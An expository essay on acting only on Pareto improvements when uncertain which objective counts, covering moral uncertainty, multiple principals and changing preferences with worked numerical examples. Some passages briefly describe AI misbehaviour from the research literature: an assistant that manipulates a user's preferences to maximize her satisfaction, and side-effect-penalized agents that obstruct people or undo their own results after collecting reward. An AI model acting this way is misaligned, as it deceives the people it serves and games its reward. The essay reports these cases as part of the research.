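# Acting only on Pareto improvements when it is uncertain whose objective counts

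## Several candidate objectives and no agreed way to weigh them

A Pareto improvement is a change that is better by at least one standard and worse by none. In economics, the standards are usually different people's preferences, so a trade that makes one party richer and nobody poorer is a Pareto improvement. The idea also applies to any agent that faces several standards and cannot tell which should govern its choice. The standards may be rival moral theories, the wishes of several people the agent serves, or one person's wishes at different times. Such an agent could adopt the cautious policy of changing course only for a Pareto improvement. This policy has no settled name, but "Pareto-only rule" is a convenient label.

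The policy looks best when following it requires no sacrifice. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a diner, Jane, who must choose between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case neither dish is morally better. But she takes seriously the view that it does have value, which would make the risotto better. Because the risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Jane would act inappropriately if she ordered the foie gras.

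This result depends heavily on the stipulation that she would enjoy the two dishes equally. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, discuss a similar case without it, in which eating meat gives the eater 10 units of welfare and deprives the animal of 100. The meal scores −90 on a theory that counts animals equally with humans and +10 on a theory that counts only humans, while abstaining scores 0 on both. Neither option is a Pareto improvement on the other. If the agent's present habit is the starting point, the Pareto-only rule therefore keeps both vegetarians and meat-eaters in their current habits, however confident they are in one of the theories.

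### Three cases

In the most discussed case, the candidate objectives come from moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Alice has £20, which would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she must give the money away or may spend it on dinner. This is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about moral matters themselves rather than about what will happen.

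Alice could try to handle this uncertainty as she would handle uncertainty about the weather, by weighing how likely each theory is against how much is at stake if it is true, but she would need a way to compare the stakes across theories. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, gives the example of an action that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, as creating a moderately happy person might. Someone who divides her confidence between maximizing the total and maximizing the average has to decide how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other, and neither theory provides a way to do that. The comparison is even harder when theories differ more deeply. Utilitarianism and a theory of rights give conflicting verdicts on killing one person to save fifty, and MacAskill and colleagues find no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake in the decision.

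Some philosophers deny that Alice has this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their view, externalism, on which what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on her beliefs about them. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs did matter in this way, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she holds that it does not. The usual reply is that people have to decide with only their uncertain beliefs to go on. Even if externalism is right, the objection applies only to uncertainty between moral theories, so an arbitrator whose two clients want different things would still have the problem.

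*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) concerns an agent that acts for several people, companies or states, called "principals", with no agreed way to weigh their objectives. In the paper's example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot can produce the scores (30, 0), (20, 20) or (0, 30), and switching from any of these divisions to another takes cake away from Alice or Bob.

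The same difficulty arises in software that serves a whole office. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on tasks in which several users gave instructions to one assistant. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new product, while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The paper defines the assistant's task as maximizing a weighted sum of the users' utilities under constraints, such as not satisfying a junior user's request at the expense of a senior user's conflicting one. The weights and constraints were fixed in advance, but leading models often failed to follow these priorities when the users' aims conflicted. The paper leaves to future work how to combine preferences when no such rule is available, which is the case where the Pareto-only rule is mainly of interest.

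The remaining case has only one client. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues' *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), another Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to disregard this and order fast food, it is unclear which instruction it should obey. Carroll and colleagues add that an assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction might learn that the easiest way is to soothe her worries about health until she is content with a bad diet. She would then endorse what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

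According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), serving what Alice would want if she were well informed helps when her underlying preferences are stable and only her beliefs have changed, but not when her informed preferences themselves change. Simply serving her latest preferences is not a solution either, because a snapshot of changing preferences may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose moral judgements shift over time, and says that the right judgement to use depends on why they differ. A later judgement may be better formed, or the person may have made it when they had stopped attending to all the information.

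### Credences and claims

All three cases involve several rankings of the options, a single choice to make, and no agreed rate for trading a gain on one ranking against a loss on another. They are similar enough that methods developed for one can be applied to another. MacAskill and colleagues borrow from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and replace the people with moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, do the same with bargaining theory. They describe moral uncertainty as a conflict among parts of an agent in which "only the agent as a whole can act".

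But theories, unlike people, may be false. If Alice is 90 per cent confident that she may spend her £20 on dinner, there is a 90 per cent chance that the meal is not wrong, contrary to the strict theory. Bob's loss of his cake is a loss whatever anyone believes. MacAskill and colleagues describe theories, unlike individuals, as "objects of credences", and they weight each theory by the agent's degree of belief in it. Degrees of belief don't determine how much weight a person should get. Seniority, a contract or a principle of equality might, but each needs its own argument.

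People also have claims, meaning that they can object on their own behalf to what an agent does to them. Contractualists hold that correct moral norms are those no individual could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they typically refuse to let many small claims add up to outweigh one person's much weightier claim. Someone who thinks this way has at least the beginnings of a reason to let each person block a change. It is much less clear why a theory should have that power, since overriding a false theory wrongs nobody. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that theories bargain only metaphorically, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree.

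One person's successive preferences fall somewhere between these cases. The earlier Alice and the later Alice are both real, so both seem to have claims, but it is uncertain whether a given set of her preferences deserves any authority, particularly if somebody manipulated her into having them. Carroll and colleagues also stress that the agent can influence which preferences come to exist, and therefore which preferences its actions are later judged by. In their example, Bob wants an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he one day comes to believe them. Exposure would make him a believer, and he would then want the system always to show them.

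### The terms

A *candidate objective* is anything in these cases that might be the one the agent should serve: a moral theory, a person's preferences, or the preferences of a past or future self. The agent's *credence* in a candidate objective is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it assigns to that objective being the right one. "Credence" fits only loosely when the candidates are several people's preferences, because the agent may be quite sure that it should serve them all.

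*Choiceworthiness* is how good an option is according to one candidate objective. MacAskill and colleagues use the word for moral theories and explain it as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Some objectives only rank the options. On Kant's ethics, as they read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. Other objectives also fix the relative sizes of the gaps, so choiceworthiness can be written as a number, though the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

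Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be the choiceworthiness of option *x* on objective *i*. A change from *x* to *y* is a *Pareto improvement* when *u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every candidate objective *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*y*) > *u*ᵢ(*x*) for at least one. The definition compares scores only within each objective, so multiplying all the scores on one objective by a hundred doesn't affect which changes qualify. The rule's main theoretical attraction is that it doesn't require deciding how much a gain on one objective counts against a loss on another, and it works even for an objective that only ranks the options.

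An option is *Pareto-efficient* when no available option is a Pareto improvement on it. All three divisions of the cake are Pareto-efficient, including the two that leave somebody with nothing, so efficiency does not guarantee fairness.

A *lottery* is an option that chooses among other options at random, with fixed probabilities. Critch and Russell allow their agent to draw one policy at random at the start and follow it. The lottery's value to each principal is the average of the policies' values to that principal, weighted by their probabilities. Such averages make sense only for objectives that specify the relative sizes of the differences in value between options, so the rule applies to fewer objectives when the agent uses lotteries.

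Versions of the rule already exist in the literature. Carroll and colleagues use the name ParetoUD for an objective that compares an AI system's policy with inaction. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on people whose parts have conflicting goals, considers a system that "makes all the Pareto-improvement steps".

### A foundation with five plans

Suppose a charitable foundation has credence one half in each of two moral theories. Its current plan scores 0 on both, and it could adopt any of four others.

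| Plan | Score on the first theory | Score on the second theory | Pareto improvement on the current plan? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Current plan | 0 | 0 | – |
| A | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | No |
| C | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 3 | Yes |

A, C and D all score above 0 on both theories, so each is a Pareto improvement on what the foundation does now. B offers by far the largest gain in the table, 10 points on the first theory, but it is not a Pareto improvement because it scores one point below the current plan on the second. Under the Pareto-only rule, a loss on either theory is enough to block a change.

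Suppose the foundation adopts A. Moving to D would raise the score on the first theory from 1 to 3 but lower the score on the second from 4 to 3, and C and B score even lower on the second. From D, moving to A would lower the first score by 2 points, while moving to C or B would lower the second by 2 or 4 points, respectively. From C, moving to A or D would lower the first score, and moving to B would lower the second. Returning to the original plan would lower both scores in every case. So the rule allows no further move after the foundation picks any of the three, and it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

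Allowing lotteries between plans loosens this restriction a little. If the foundation chooses D with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the expected scores are 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 on the first theory and 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 on the second. This lottery beats C on both theories, so C is Pareto-efficient among the five plans but not once lotteries are available. It also beats the current plan on both theories, although it might result in B. Plans A and D remain efficient, and a foundation that had adopted either of them would still be unable to change plans.

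The Pareto-only rule permits the foundation to switch to A, C or D but not B, and with only the five plans available it forbids any further change after that. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) selects the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of scores, which is B if a point on one theory is worth a point on the other. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops Bostrom's proposal for a moral parliament, in which delegates for each theory, in numbers proportional to credence, negotiate and vote. Two equal delegations choosing among the five plans would most naturally settle on D, though much depends on the parliament's procedure. Is it sound policy for the foundation to turn down 10 points on one theory to avoid losing one on the other, and then to stay permanently with whichever improvement it happened to choose first?

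## The rule stated exactly

The first part of the rule, the *sufficiency claim*, is that an agent may always replace its baseline (the state or plan to which it compares a change) with a Pareto improvement on it. The foundation may therefore adopt plan A, C or D. The second part, the *necessity claim*, is that the agent may make no other change, so the foundation must refuse plan B. An argument for either claim does little to support the other.

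Sufficiency needs careful wording, even though it sounds almost trivial. Read literally, it lets the foundation adopt C even when an available lottery between B and D would beat C on both theories. It is safer to read it as applying only to a choice between two options, the change and the baseline. Even a supporter of MEC can accept that version, because a Pareto improvement never lowers a credence-weighted sum. She would still pick B from the full list.

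One doubt about sufficiency comes from Mongin (2017), who argues that when people agree for conflicting reasons, their unanimity is spurious and "has no normative standing". Two residents might both back a new road, one because she wants the town to grow and expects the road to bring people in, the other because he wants it to shrink and expects the road to take people away. Their agreement doesn't seem to count for much. But this kind of unanimity depends on a disagreement about facts, so it doesn't arise when a single agent scores every moral theory using the same factual beliefs.

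Necessity is the more contentious claim. It lets a theory with credence 0.01 block a change just as easily as a theory with credence 0.99. It also doesn't follow from the claim that Pareto improvements are good, since other changes might be good too. Anyone who defends necessity has to explain what is wrong with those other changes.

### Expected scores and actual outcomes

When the results of a change are uncertain, the definition of a Pareto improvement can apply to expected scores or to the results themselves. In the *expectation version* of the rule, the change must not lower any objective's expected score and must raise at least one. In the *every-outcome version*, every possible result must be at least as good as the baseline on every objective, and at least one result must be better on some objective.

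Suppose the foundation will adopt B with probability 1/4 and D otherwise. The expected score is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 3 = 4.75 on the first theory and ¼ × (−1) + ¾ × 3 = 2 on the second. Both are above 0, so the lottery passes in expectation. It fails the every-outcome version because one possible outcome is B, which scores −1 on the second theory.

The two versions can permit very different choices. If *p* is the probability of B, the lottery's expected score on the second theory is 3 − 4*p*, which is at least 0 as long as *p* is no more than 3/4. A foundation that is forbidden to choose B outright may therefore accept a 75 per cent chance of it. If B comes up and becomes the new baseline, the rule forbids the foundation to switch to any other plan, since they all score less than 10 on the first theory.

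Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give a reason to distrust expected scores when the objectives belong to people. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them medicine. She can give both children a safe medicine or both a risky one. The safe medicine leaves each child with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). The risky one leaves one child with excellent sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The risky medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so it is a Pareto improvement on the safe one in expectation. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, so if she knew which child would get the worse result, she would choose the safe medicine, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that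 she should choose the safe medicine now, since she already knows she would choose it with full information.

They see a similar conflict in a 2009 decision by a US task force to advise against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that screening would leave each woman modestly worse off in expectation, although it would have helped those who were going to end up worst off. The argument is much weaker when the objectives are moral theories. Bill can complain that he did badly so that Adam could do well, but an option's low score on one theory isn't a misfortune for anybody.

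Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that people's expected scores can also depend on how they are described. If the children are called "Adam" and "Bill", each has an expected score of 0.825 from the risky medicine. If they are described as "the luckier child" and "the unluckier child", the unluckier child is certain to get 0.65 from it and does better with the safe medicine. Mahtani concludes that Pareto superiority between actions is ill defined without limits on which descriptions are acceptable.

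Carroll and colleagues use the expectation version of the rule, calling an AI system's policy *unambiguously desirable* if its expected reward is at least as high as that of inaction on every reward function the person might come to have. ParetoUD requires an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy Pareto-improves on, so it is stricter than a rule that only permits Pareto improvements. It guarantees that none of the person's possible "selves" has a lower expected reward than under inaction. They present this as a guarantee that no self comes to harm, but any self could still end up worse off through bad luck.

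### Steps, plans and changes of objective

An agent can apply the rule to each step separately or to a whole policy, and the choice matters when a gain in one step would offset a loss in another. Suppose the foundation is considering two grants whose effects add up. One would change its scores by +10 on the first theory and −1 on the second, and the other by −1 and +10. The rule forbids each grant on its own but permits the two together, because together they add 9 points on each theory.

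Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* finds a similar problem with following whichever theory one has most credence in. In some sequences of choices, that approach yields less expected moral value than the opposite choices would have, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence. The paper shows that the problem extends to several other methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. A foundation that refuses both grants is in the same position, because accepting both would have been better on each theory.

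The step-by-step version must also specify what happens to the baseline after a change. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), who study choices that never leave an agent worse off than some reference alternative, mention two natural references: the option chosen at the previous stage and the bundle of goods the agent started with. If the reference is the previous choice, every improvement raises the standard for the next one. Choosing the initial baseline is a separate problem.

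The agent might change its own objective as well as its actions, for example by dropping a theory or fixing an exchange rate between two theories. The natural test is to score what it would do afterwards on the original candidate objectives. If the foundation dropped its second theory, it would choose B, so the change would fail the test even before any money moved. If it resolved to take the plan with the highest total score among those that lower neither score, it would choose D, and the change would pass.

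### Rules that are easy to confuse with it

Avoiding dominated options is a different policy from the Pareto-only rule. An option is dominated if some available option is a Pareto improvement on it, as with Jane's foie gras. The foundation's current plan is also dominated, so a policy of avoiding dominated options requires the foundation to leave it, while the Pareto-only rule just allows it to leave. But nothing dominates B, so a foundation whose only rule is to avoid dominated options may choose it. Followers of MEC also avoid dominated options if every theory has some credence, because a Pareto improvement then always raises the weighted sum.

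Some people might go further and hold that any Pareto-efficient option is acceptable. This adds the claim that no other principle is needed to choose among the undominated options, which a follower of MEC would deny. Of the five plans, this view would make A, B, C and D all acceptable, wherever the foundation started. Under the Pareto-only rule, the acceptable plans depend on the starting point, so a foundation that started at B could not move to D.

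*Safe Pareto improvements* are a concept from bargaining theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, describes them informally as changes to how agents negotiate that make them all better off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines them as transformations **f** of the players' combined strategies **p** such that, for any **p**, every player does at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**.

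In one of the Center's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent, and if they fail to agree, one of them will trigger a doomsday device. They could commit in advance to make the same demands but, if the talks fail, to fight for control without the device. Both would be better off, and neither would have to accept a smaller share or agree on what a fair share is.

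These improvements are "safe" because nobody has to predict how the agents will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken, a game in which each hopes the other will give way, or a trivial game that pays them $5 each. Chicken has several equilibria, outcomes from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and which game is better for Alice and Bob depends on which equilibrium they would reach. A safe improvement is a game whose outcome is known to be better than the original's without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also requires at least one possible outcome to be strictly better.

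Safe Pareto improvements address uncertainty about how the parties will behave, whereas the Pareto-only rule concerns uncertainty about which objective the agent should serve. Unlike the rule, a safe Pareto improvement doesn't need a single fixed baseline, because it pairs each way the original negotiation might have gone with a better replacement.

### The unanimity order and its weights

All versions of the Pareto-only rule rely on the *unanimity order*, which ranks *x* at least as high as *y* when *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*) for every candidate objective *i*. The order is transitive, so if *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then *x* ranks at least as high as *z*. But it is incomplete, because it leaves a pair unranked when two objectives rank that pair in opposite ways. The foundation's five plans form ten pairs, and the order ranks only three of them, the current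 plan against each of A, C and D. Adding another objective can never rank a pair that was unranked, and it may leave more pairs unranked.

Unranked options need not be equally good. If A and D were equally good, any improvement to A would make it better than D. But if A's scores rose from (1, 4) to (1.1, 4.1), it would still be worse than D on the first theory and better on the second. *Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters*, the opening chapter of a book on economic choice, gives the example of two people choosing a film who each claim to be indifferent and ask the other to decide. Exact indifference should be a rare coincidence, so an inability to rank the films explains much better why such conversations are common.

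The order alone doesn't determine what an agent should do about an unranked pair. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) proposes incomplete orders as objectives for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, because several attractive principles about the welfare of populations together rank outcomes in a cycle, which no complete and transitive order can do. Leaving some comparisons open avoids the cycle, though he proves that at least two of the principles must then hold only uncertainly. When a system faces unranked options, he suggests doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, or doing research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal. The Pareto-only rule combines the unanimity order with doing nothing.

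One can also describe the unanimity order in terms of weights. Give each objective *i* a weight *w*ᵢ of zero or more. Then *x* is at least as good as *y* on every objective exactly when

Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*y*)

for every set of non-negative weights. To prove this, suppose first that *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i*. Multiplying each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight preserves it, and adding them up gives the inequality between the sums. Now suppose instead that the inequality between the sums holds for all non-negative weights. Then it holds when objective *i* has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0, in which case it reduces to *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*). Since *i* could be any of the objectives, *x* is at least as good as *y* on all of them.

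If all the weights are positive and *x* is a Pareto improvement on *y*, the weighted sum for *x* is strictly higher, because at least one term is larger and none is smaller.

This shows how demanding the necessity claim is. Let the first theory have weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*. B's weighted score is then 10*w* − (1 − *w*) = 11*w* − 1, which is above the current plan's score of 0 whenever *w* is more than 1/11. So the foundation has to refuse B because of weights that make one point on the second theory count for more than ten points on the first.

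An agent could ignore such extreme weights. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, studies rankings that require agreement only among the weights in a chosen set. If the set contains all non-negative weights, the result is the unanimity order, and smaller sets leave fewer pairs unranked. A foundation confident only that *w* lay between 1/4 and 3/4 could rank B above its current plan but still couldn't rank B against D. But being that confident already involves a rough intertheoretic comparison, which using the full set of weights avoids.

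Danan also considers deciding the unranked cases by judging each option by the weights least favourable to it. If all weights are admitted, each plan is judged by its lower score, and the foundation would choose D. Unlike staying put, this procedure needs a common scale, because it requires comparing a plan's score on one theory with its score on another.

### Inertia and the committee with vetoes

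Bewley (2002) gives a formal account of keeping the status quo in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986. He considers people who can't settle on a single probability for an event. Such a person has a set of *priors*, or candidate probability distributions, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every prior in the set. Bewley adds an *inertia assumption*, that the person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. Suppose she thinks an event's probability is between 1/6 and 1/3, and a ticket pays one unit of utility if the event happens. She will buy the ticket only for less than 1/6 of a unit and sell it only for more than 1/3. At any price in between, she neither buys nor sells.

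The same mathematics applies to moral uncertainty if one treats "this theory is true" as a possible state of the world. A prior then assigns a credence to each theory. If the agent admits every possible prior, the all-weights equivalence gives the unanimity order. Bewley's decision makers are slightly less cautious because his theorem excludes priors that assign any state zero probability.

Bewley offers three accounts of what the status quo is. In the simplest, an unforeseen option turns up, and the status quo is whatever the person was already planning to do. In another, the person foresees that new options will arrive and chooses a lifetime plan that uses them only where they are an improvement under every prior. Bewley proves that, if the new options are suitably independent of everything else, some plan of this kind is undominated. In the loosest account, people can't plan for everything,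 and they abandon their rough plans only when they have to in order to do better.

Inertia can leave someone who fails to plan ahead worse off. In an example of Bewley's, a borrower ignores a small chance that somebody will later offer her insurance. When the offer comes, the insurance is a loss under one of her priors, so she turns it down. If she had considered the possibility at the start, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance, which would have been better under all her priors.

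Bewley argues only that inertia is compatible with rationality. He calls inertia "an extra assumption" and accepts that choosing a plan one can't rank against the starting point would be equally rational. His argument supports allowing the agent to stay at the starting point, but not the necessity claim that the agent must stay there.

John Wentworth's 2019 essay "Why Subagents?" reaches a similar idea from the opposite direction, by inferring objectives from an agent's behaviour. His agent will trade a plain pizza for one with pepperoni or one with mushrooms, and will trade either of those for a pizza with both. But it won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms, or the reverse. No single utility function can explain this. If it ranked one of the two higher, the agent would trade the other for it, and if it ranked them equally, the agent would be willing to swap. A committee of two can explain it,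 if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each can veto any trade that makes things worse by its own standard.

Wentworth claims that a committee like this can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member is one axis of a space, and each option is a point placed so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when no member ranks the first lower and at least one ranks it higher. The smallest number of members that can do this is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is always finite when there are finitely many options. For the pizzas it is two, with plain at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1).

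So an agent with consistent but incomplete preferences, which keeps what it has whenever it can't rank a change, behaves as if it followed the Pareto-only rule for some set of objectives. The committee members are only a mathematical device and needn't correspond to any moral theory or person. Their vetoes also don't determine what the agent would do if it had no pizza and had to choose between pepperoni and mushroom.

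### The case for the rule

The rule's main attraction is that it needs no intertheoretic comparisons. This gives it an advantage over MEC, but doesn't establish the necessity claim that an agent should act only on Pareto improvements. An agent that picked a Pareto-efficient option at random wouldn't need such comparisons either. Avoiding them is a reason to use the unanimity order, but the agent still needs a reason to keep the status quo when the order doesn't rank it against an alternative.

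A better argument for necessity is that every change the rule permits has an expected score at least as high as the baseline's on each candidate objective. The agent can therefore know that the change does no expected harm by the correct standard, without knowing which candidate is right or what its own credences are. Carroll and colleagues defend ParetoUD in much this way. They point out that the optimal policies under all the other objectives they compare can be worse than inaction according to at least one of the person's reward functions, which they consider an unnecessary risk.

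The guarantee covers only the objectives on the agent's list, so it gives no protection if the right one is missing. It also counts only losses from the baseline. If the first theory is true, a foundation that keeps its current plan ends up 10 points below what B would have given it, but the rule doesn't count this as a loss. The argument depends on whether making things worse is more serious than failing to make them better. It is more serious under some moral theories but not under a strict maximizing theory, and an agent uncertain between the two kinds can't assume either answer.

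Finally, nobody can lead the agent round a cycle of losing trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an academic with three job offers who prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges the academic holds the first contract again and is $60 poorer. This can't happen under the Pareto-only rule if the objectives stay fixed and each accepted option becomes the new baseline. Each permitted trade raises the sum of the scores on all objectives, so no series of permitted trades can return the agent to its starting point or leave it with something worse on every objective. With lotteries, the same reasoning applies only to expected scores.

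An agent that chose freely between unranked options would have no such protection. From A, which scores (1, 4), it might move to D at (3, 3), and then to a spoiled version of A at (1, 3.5). The unanimity order doesn't rank the two options in either swap, yet the agent ends up with something worse than A. The Pareto-only rule blocks the first swap. The chapter *Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters* likewise treats people's bias towards the status quo as a sensible protection against manipulation for those who can't rank their options, and *Choices without preferences* (2025) gives a similar analysis of status quo maintenance and the sunk cost effect.

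Refusing every unranked swap is the simplest protection, but not the only one. Bewley notes that a person who follows an undominated plan for her whole life can't become a money pump either, even if some of her individual choices are intransitive. Refusal can also leave an agent worse off, according to a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, the later essay in which Wentworth withdrew his argument. Suppose an agent that swaps A for D would then be offered an improved version of A, scoring (1.5, 4.5). If it considers one trade at a time, it will refuse D and never receive the second offer. It keeps A, although accepting both swaps would have been better on both theories.

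## What an improvement is measured against

The Pareto-only rule can't be applied until someone chooses the baseline against which a change counts as an improvement. That choice looked trivial for the foundation because it already had a plan in operation. Many agents have no such plan, or could name several starting points, and then the choice of baseline alone can determine whether the rule allows a change.

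### Eating meat

In Hänni and Popper's case, eating meat scores 10 on the human-only theory and −90 on the animal-inclusive one, while abstaining scores 0 on both. If abstaining is the baseline, the loss of 90 rules out eating meat. If eating meat is the baseline, the loss of 10 rules out abstaining. So if the baseline is what each person usually does, two people who share every belief could get opposite instructions. The rule would still forbid a habitual meat-eater to stop even if the harm to the animal were a hundred times greater, because a loss of any size on either theory rules out a change.

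Other methods don't depend on habits in this way. Hänni and Popper give the human-only theory a credence of 0.8 and the other theory 0.2, so the expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. Under MEC, both people should therefore abstain. If they followed the more probable theory, both would eat.

A defender could reply that the rule is about when to change course, and that someone with a settled habit already has one. But this doesn't help someone deciding for the first time. It also protects a habit someone fell into without thinking as firmly as one adopted after years of reflection.

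### Five possible baselines

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt need a similar baseline for their bargaining theory, to represent failure to agree. They suggest choosing whichever point makes the theory satisfactory. Their candidates are the worst outcome, a "random dictator", and a point set from outside, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. The table applies the main candidates to the foundation's five plans and adds an entitlement baseline, which is not on their list.

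| Baseline | Scores on the two theories | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 0 and 0 | Current plan, A, C or D |
| Inaction, if the current plan would decay | −5 and −5 | All five plans |
| Worst available score on each theory | 0 and −1 | All five plans |
| Entitlement, if the founder's deed promised D | 3 and 3 | Only D |
| Random dictator | 5.5 and 1.5 | No single plan, only some lotteries |

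The worst-outcome baseline combines the lowest score available on the first theory, which is the current plan's 0, with the lowest available on the second, which is B's −1. No option can score below this baseline on either theory, so it never rules anything out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider taking the worst scores among Pareto-efficient options only. That baseline is 1 and −1, and it excludes only the current plan. A low baseline does little harm in bargaining theory, which has a further procedure for choosing among the improvements. The Pareto-only rule has no such procedure, so the agent would choose freely once and could then leave that choice only for a Pareto improvement.

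An entitlement baseline, unlike the current state, lets the agent correct an injustice. Suppose that Alice and Bob each own half of Critch and Russell's cake, but Alice has taken all of it. If the baseline is the current state, the rule forbids giving Bob his half, because Alice would lose 10. An entitlement baseline would let the robot give it back. However, somebody has to decide who is entitled to what. A contract or a property law may settle that between two people, but if the candidate objectives are rival moral theories, they probably imply different entitlements, and picking a baseline would mean siding with one of them.

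Under the random dictator, the agent draws one objective at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and does what scores highest on that objective. The foundation has equal credence in its two theories. B scores highest on the first and A on the second, so the lottery's expected scores are (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 and (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5. Each of the five plans scores below this baseline on at least one theory. But choosing B with probability 5/14 and D otherwise gives 3 + 7 × 5/14 = 5.5 on the first theory and 3 − 4 × 5/14 ≈ 1.57 on the second, which narrowly improves on the baseline. Of the lotteries between B and D, only those that give B a probability between 5/14 and 3/8 improve on it. So the foundation, which could not choose B when the baseline was its current plan, must now give B more than a one-in-three chance if it considers only B and D.

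The advantage of this baseline is that it makes credences matter without any intertheoretic comparison. If the foundation had credence 0.99 in the first theory, the baseline would be 9.91 and −0.95, and the improbable second theory could no longer prevent a change to the current plan. The disadvantage is that the agent has to act at random. With Hänni and Popper's credences, the baseline in the meat case is to eat meat with probability 0.8. Raising or lowering that probability makes things worse on one of the two theories, so the rule requires the diner to choose at random, with that probability, at every dinner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that the random dictator is not well defined when several options tie for the top on one theory. Jane's two dishes tie on the theory that animals don't matter, so if she drew that theory, she would not know which dish to order.

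Setting the baseline by non-moral considerations would favour self-interest. If Alice's £20 dinner is the best option for her apart from morality, it becomes the baseline, and she may buy the bed nets only if no theory she takes seriously ranks the dinner higher.

### A world that changes by itself

"The current state" and "doing nothing" are the same baseline only if nothing would change without the agent. Research on side effects in AI has studied the difference closely because one way to make a system cautious is to penalize it for moving the world away from a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was when the system was switched on, the system has a reason to stop people from changing anything, which *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. For example, a kitchen robot might put the furniture back whenever the family moved it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise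 relative reachability* (2018) reports this kind of interference in an environment where an agent with no penalty performed well.

The usual alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the system had never acted. This can produce "offsetting", in which the system finishes its task, collects the reward and then undoes the result. Comparing each step with doing nothing from the previous step onwards removes that incentive, but it also removes the reason to repair earlier damage. If the system has already started a kitchen fire, its next step is compared with leaving the kitchen to burn.

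The Pareto-only rule requires improvements instead of penalizing change, but it has some of the same problems. Suppose the score of the foundation's current plan will fall to −5 on both theories, and the only alternative is a rescue plan that scores −1 and −2. Measured from today's scores of 0, the rescue and doing nothing are both losses, so the rule forbids both. Measured from inaction, the rescue is an improvement on both theories. The baseline therefore has to be a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing, rather than today's scores.

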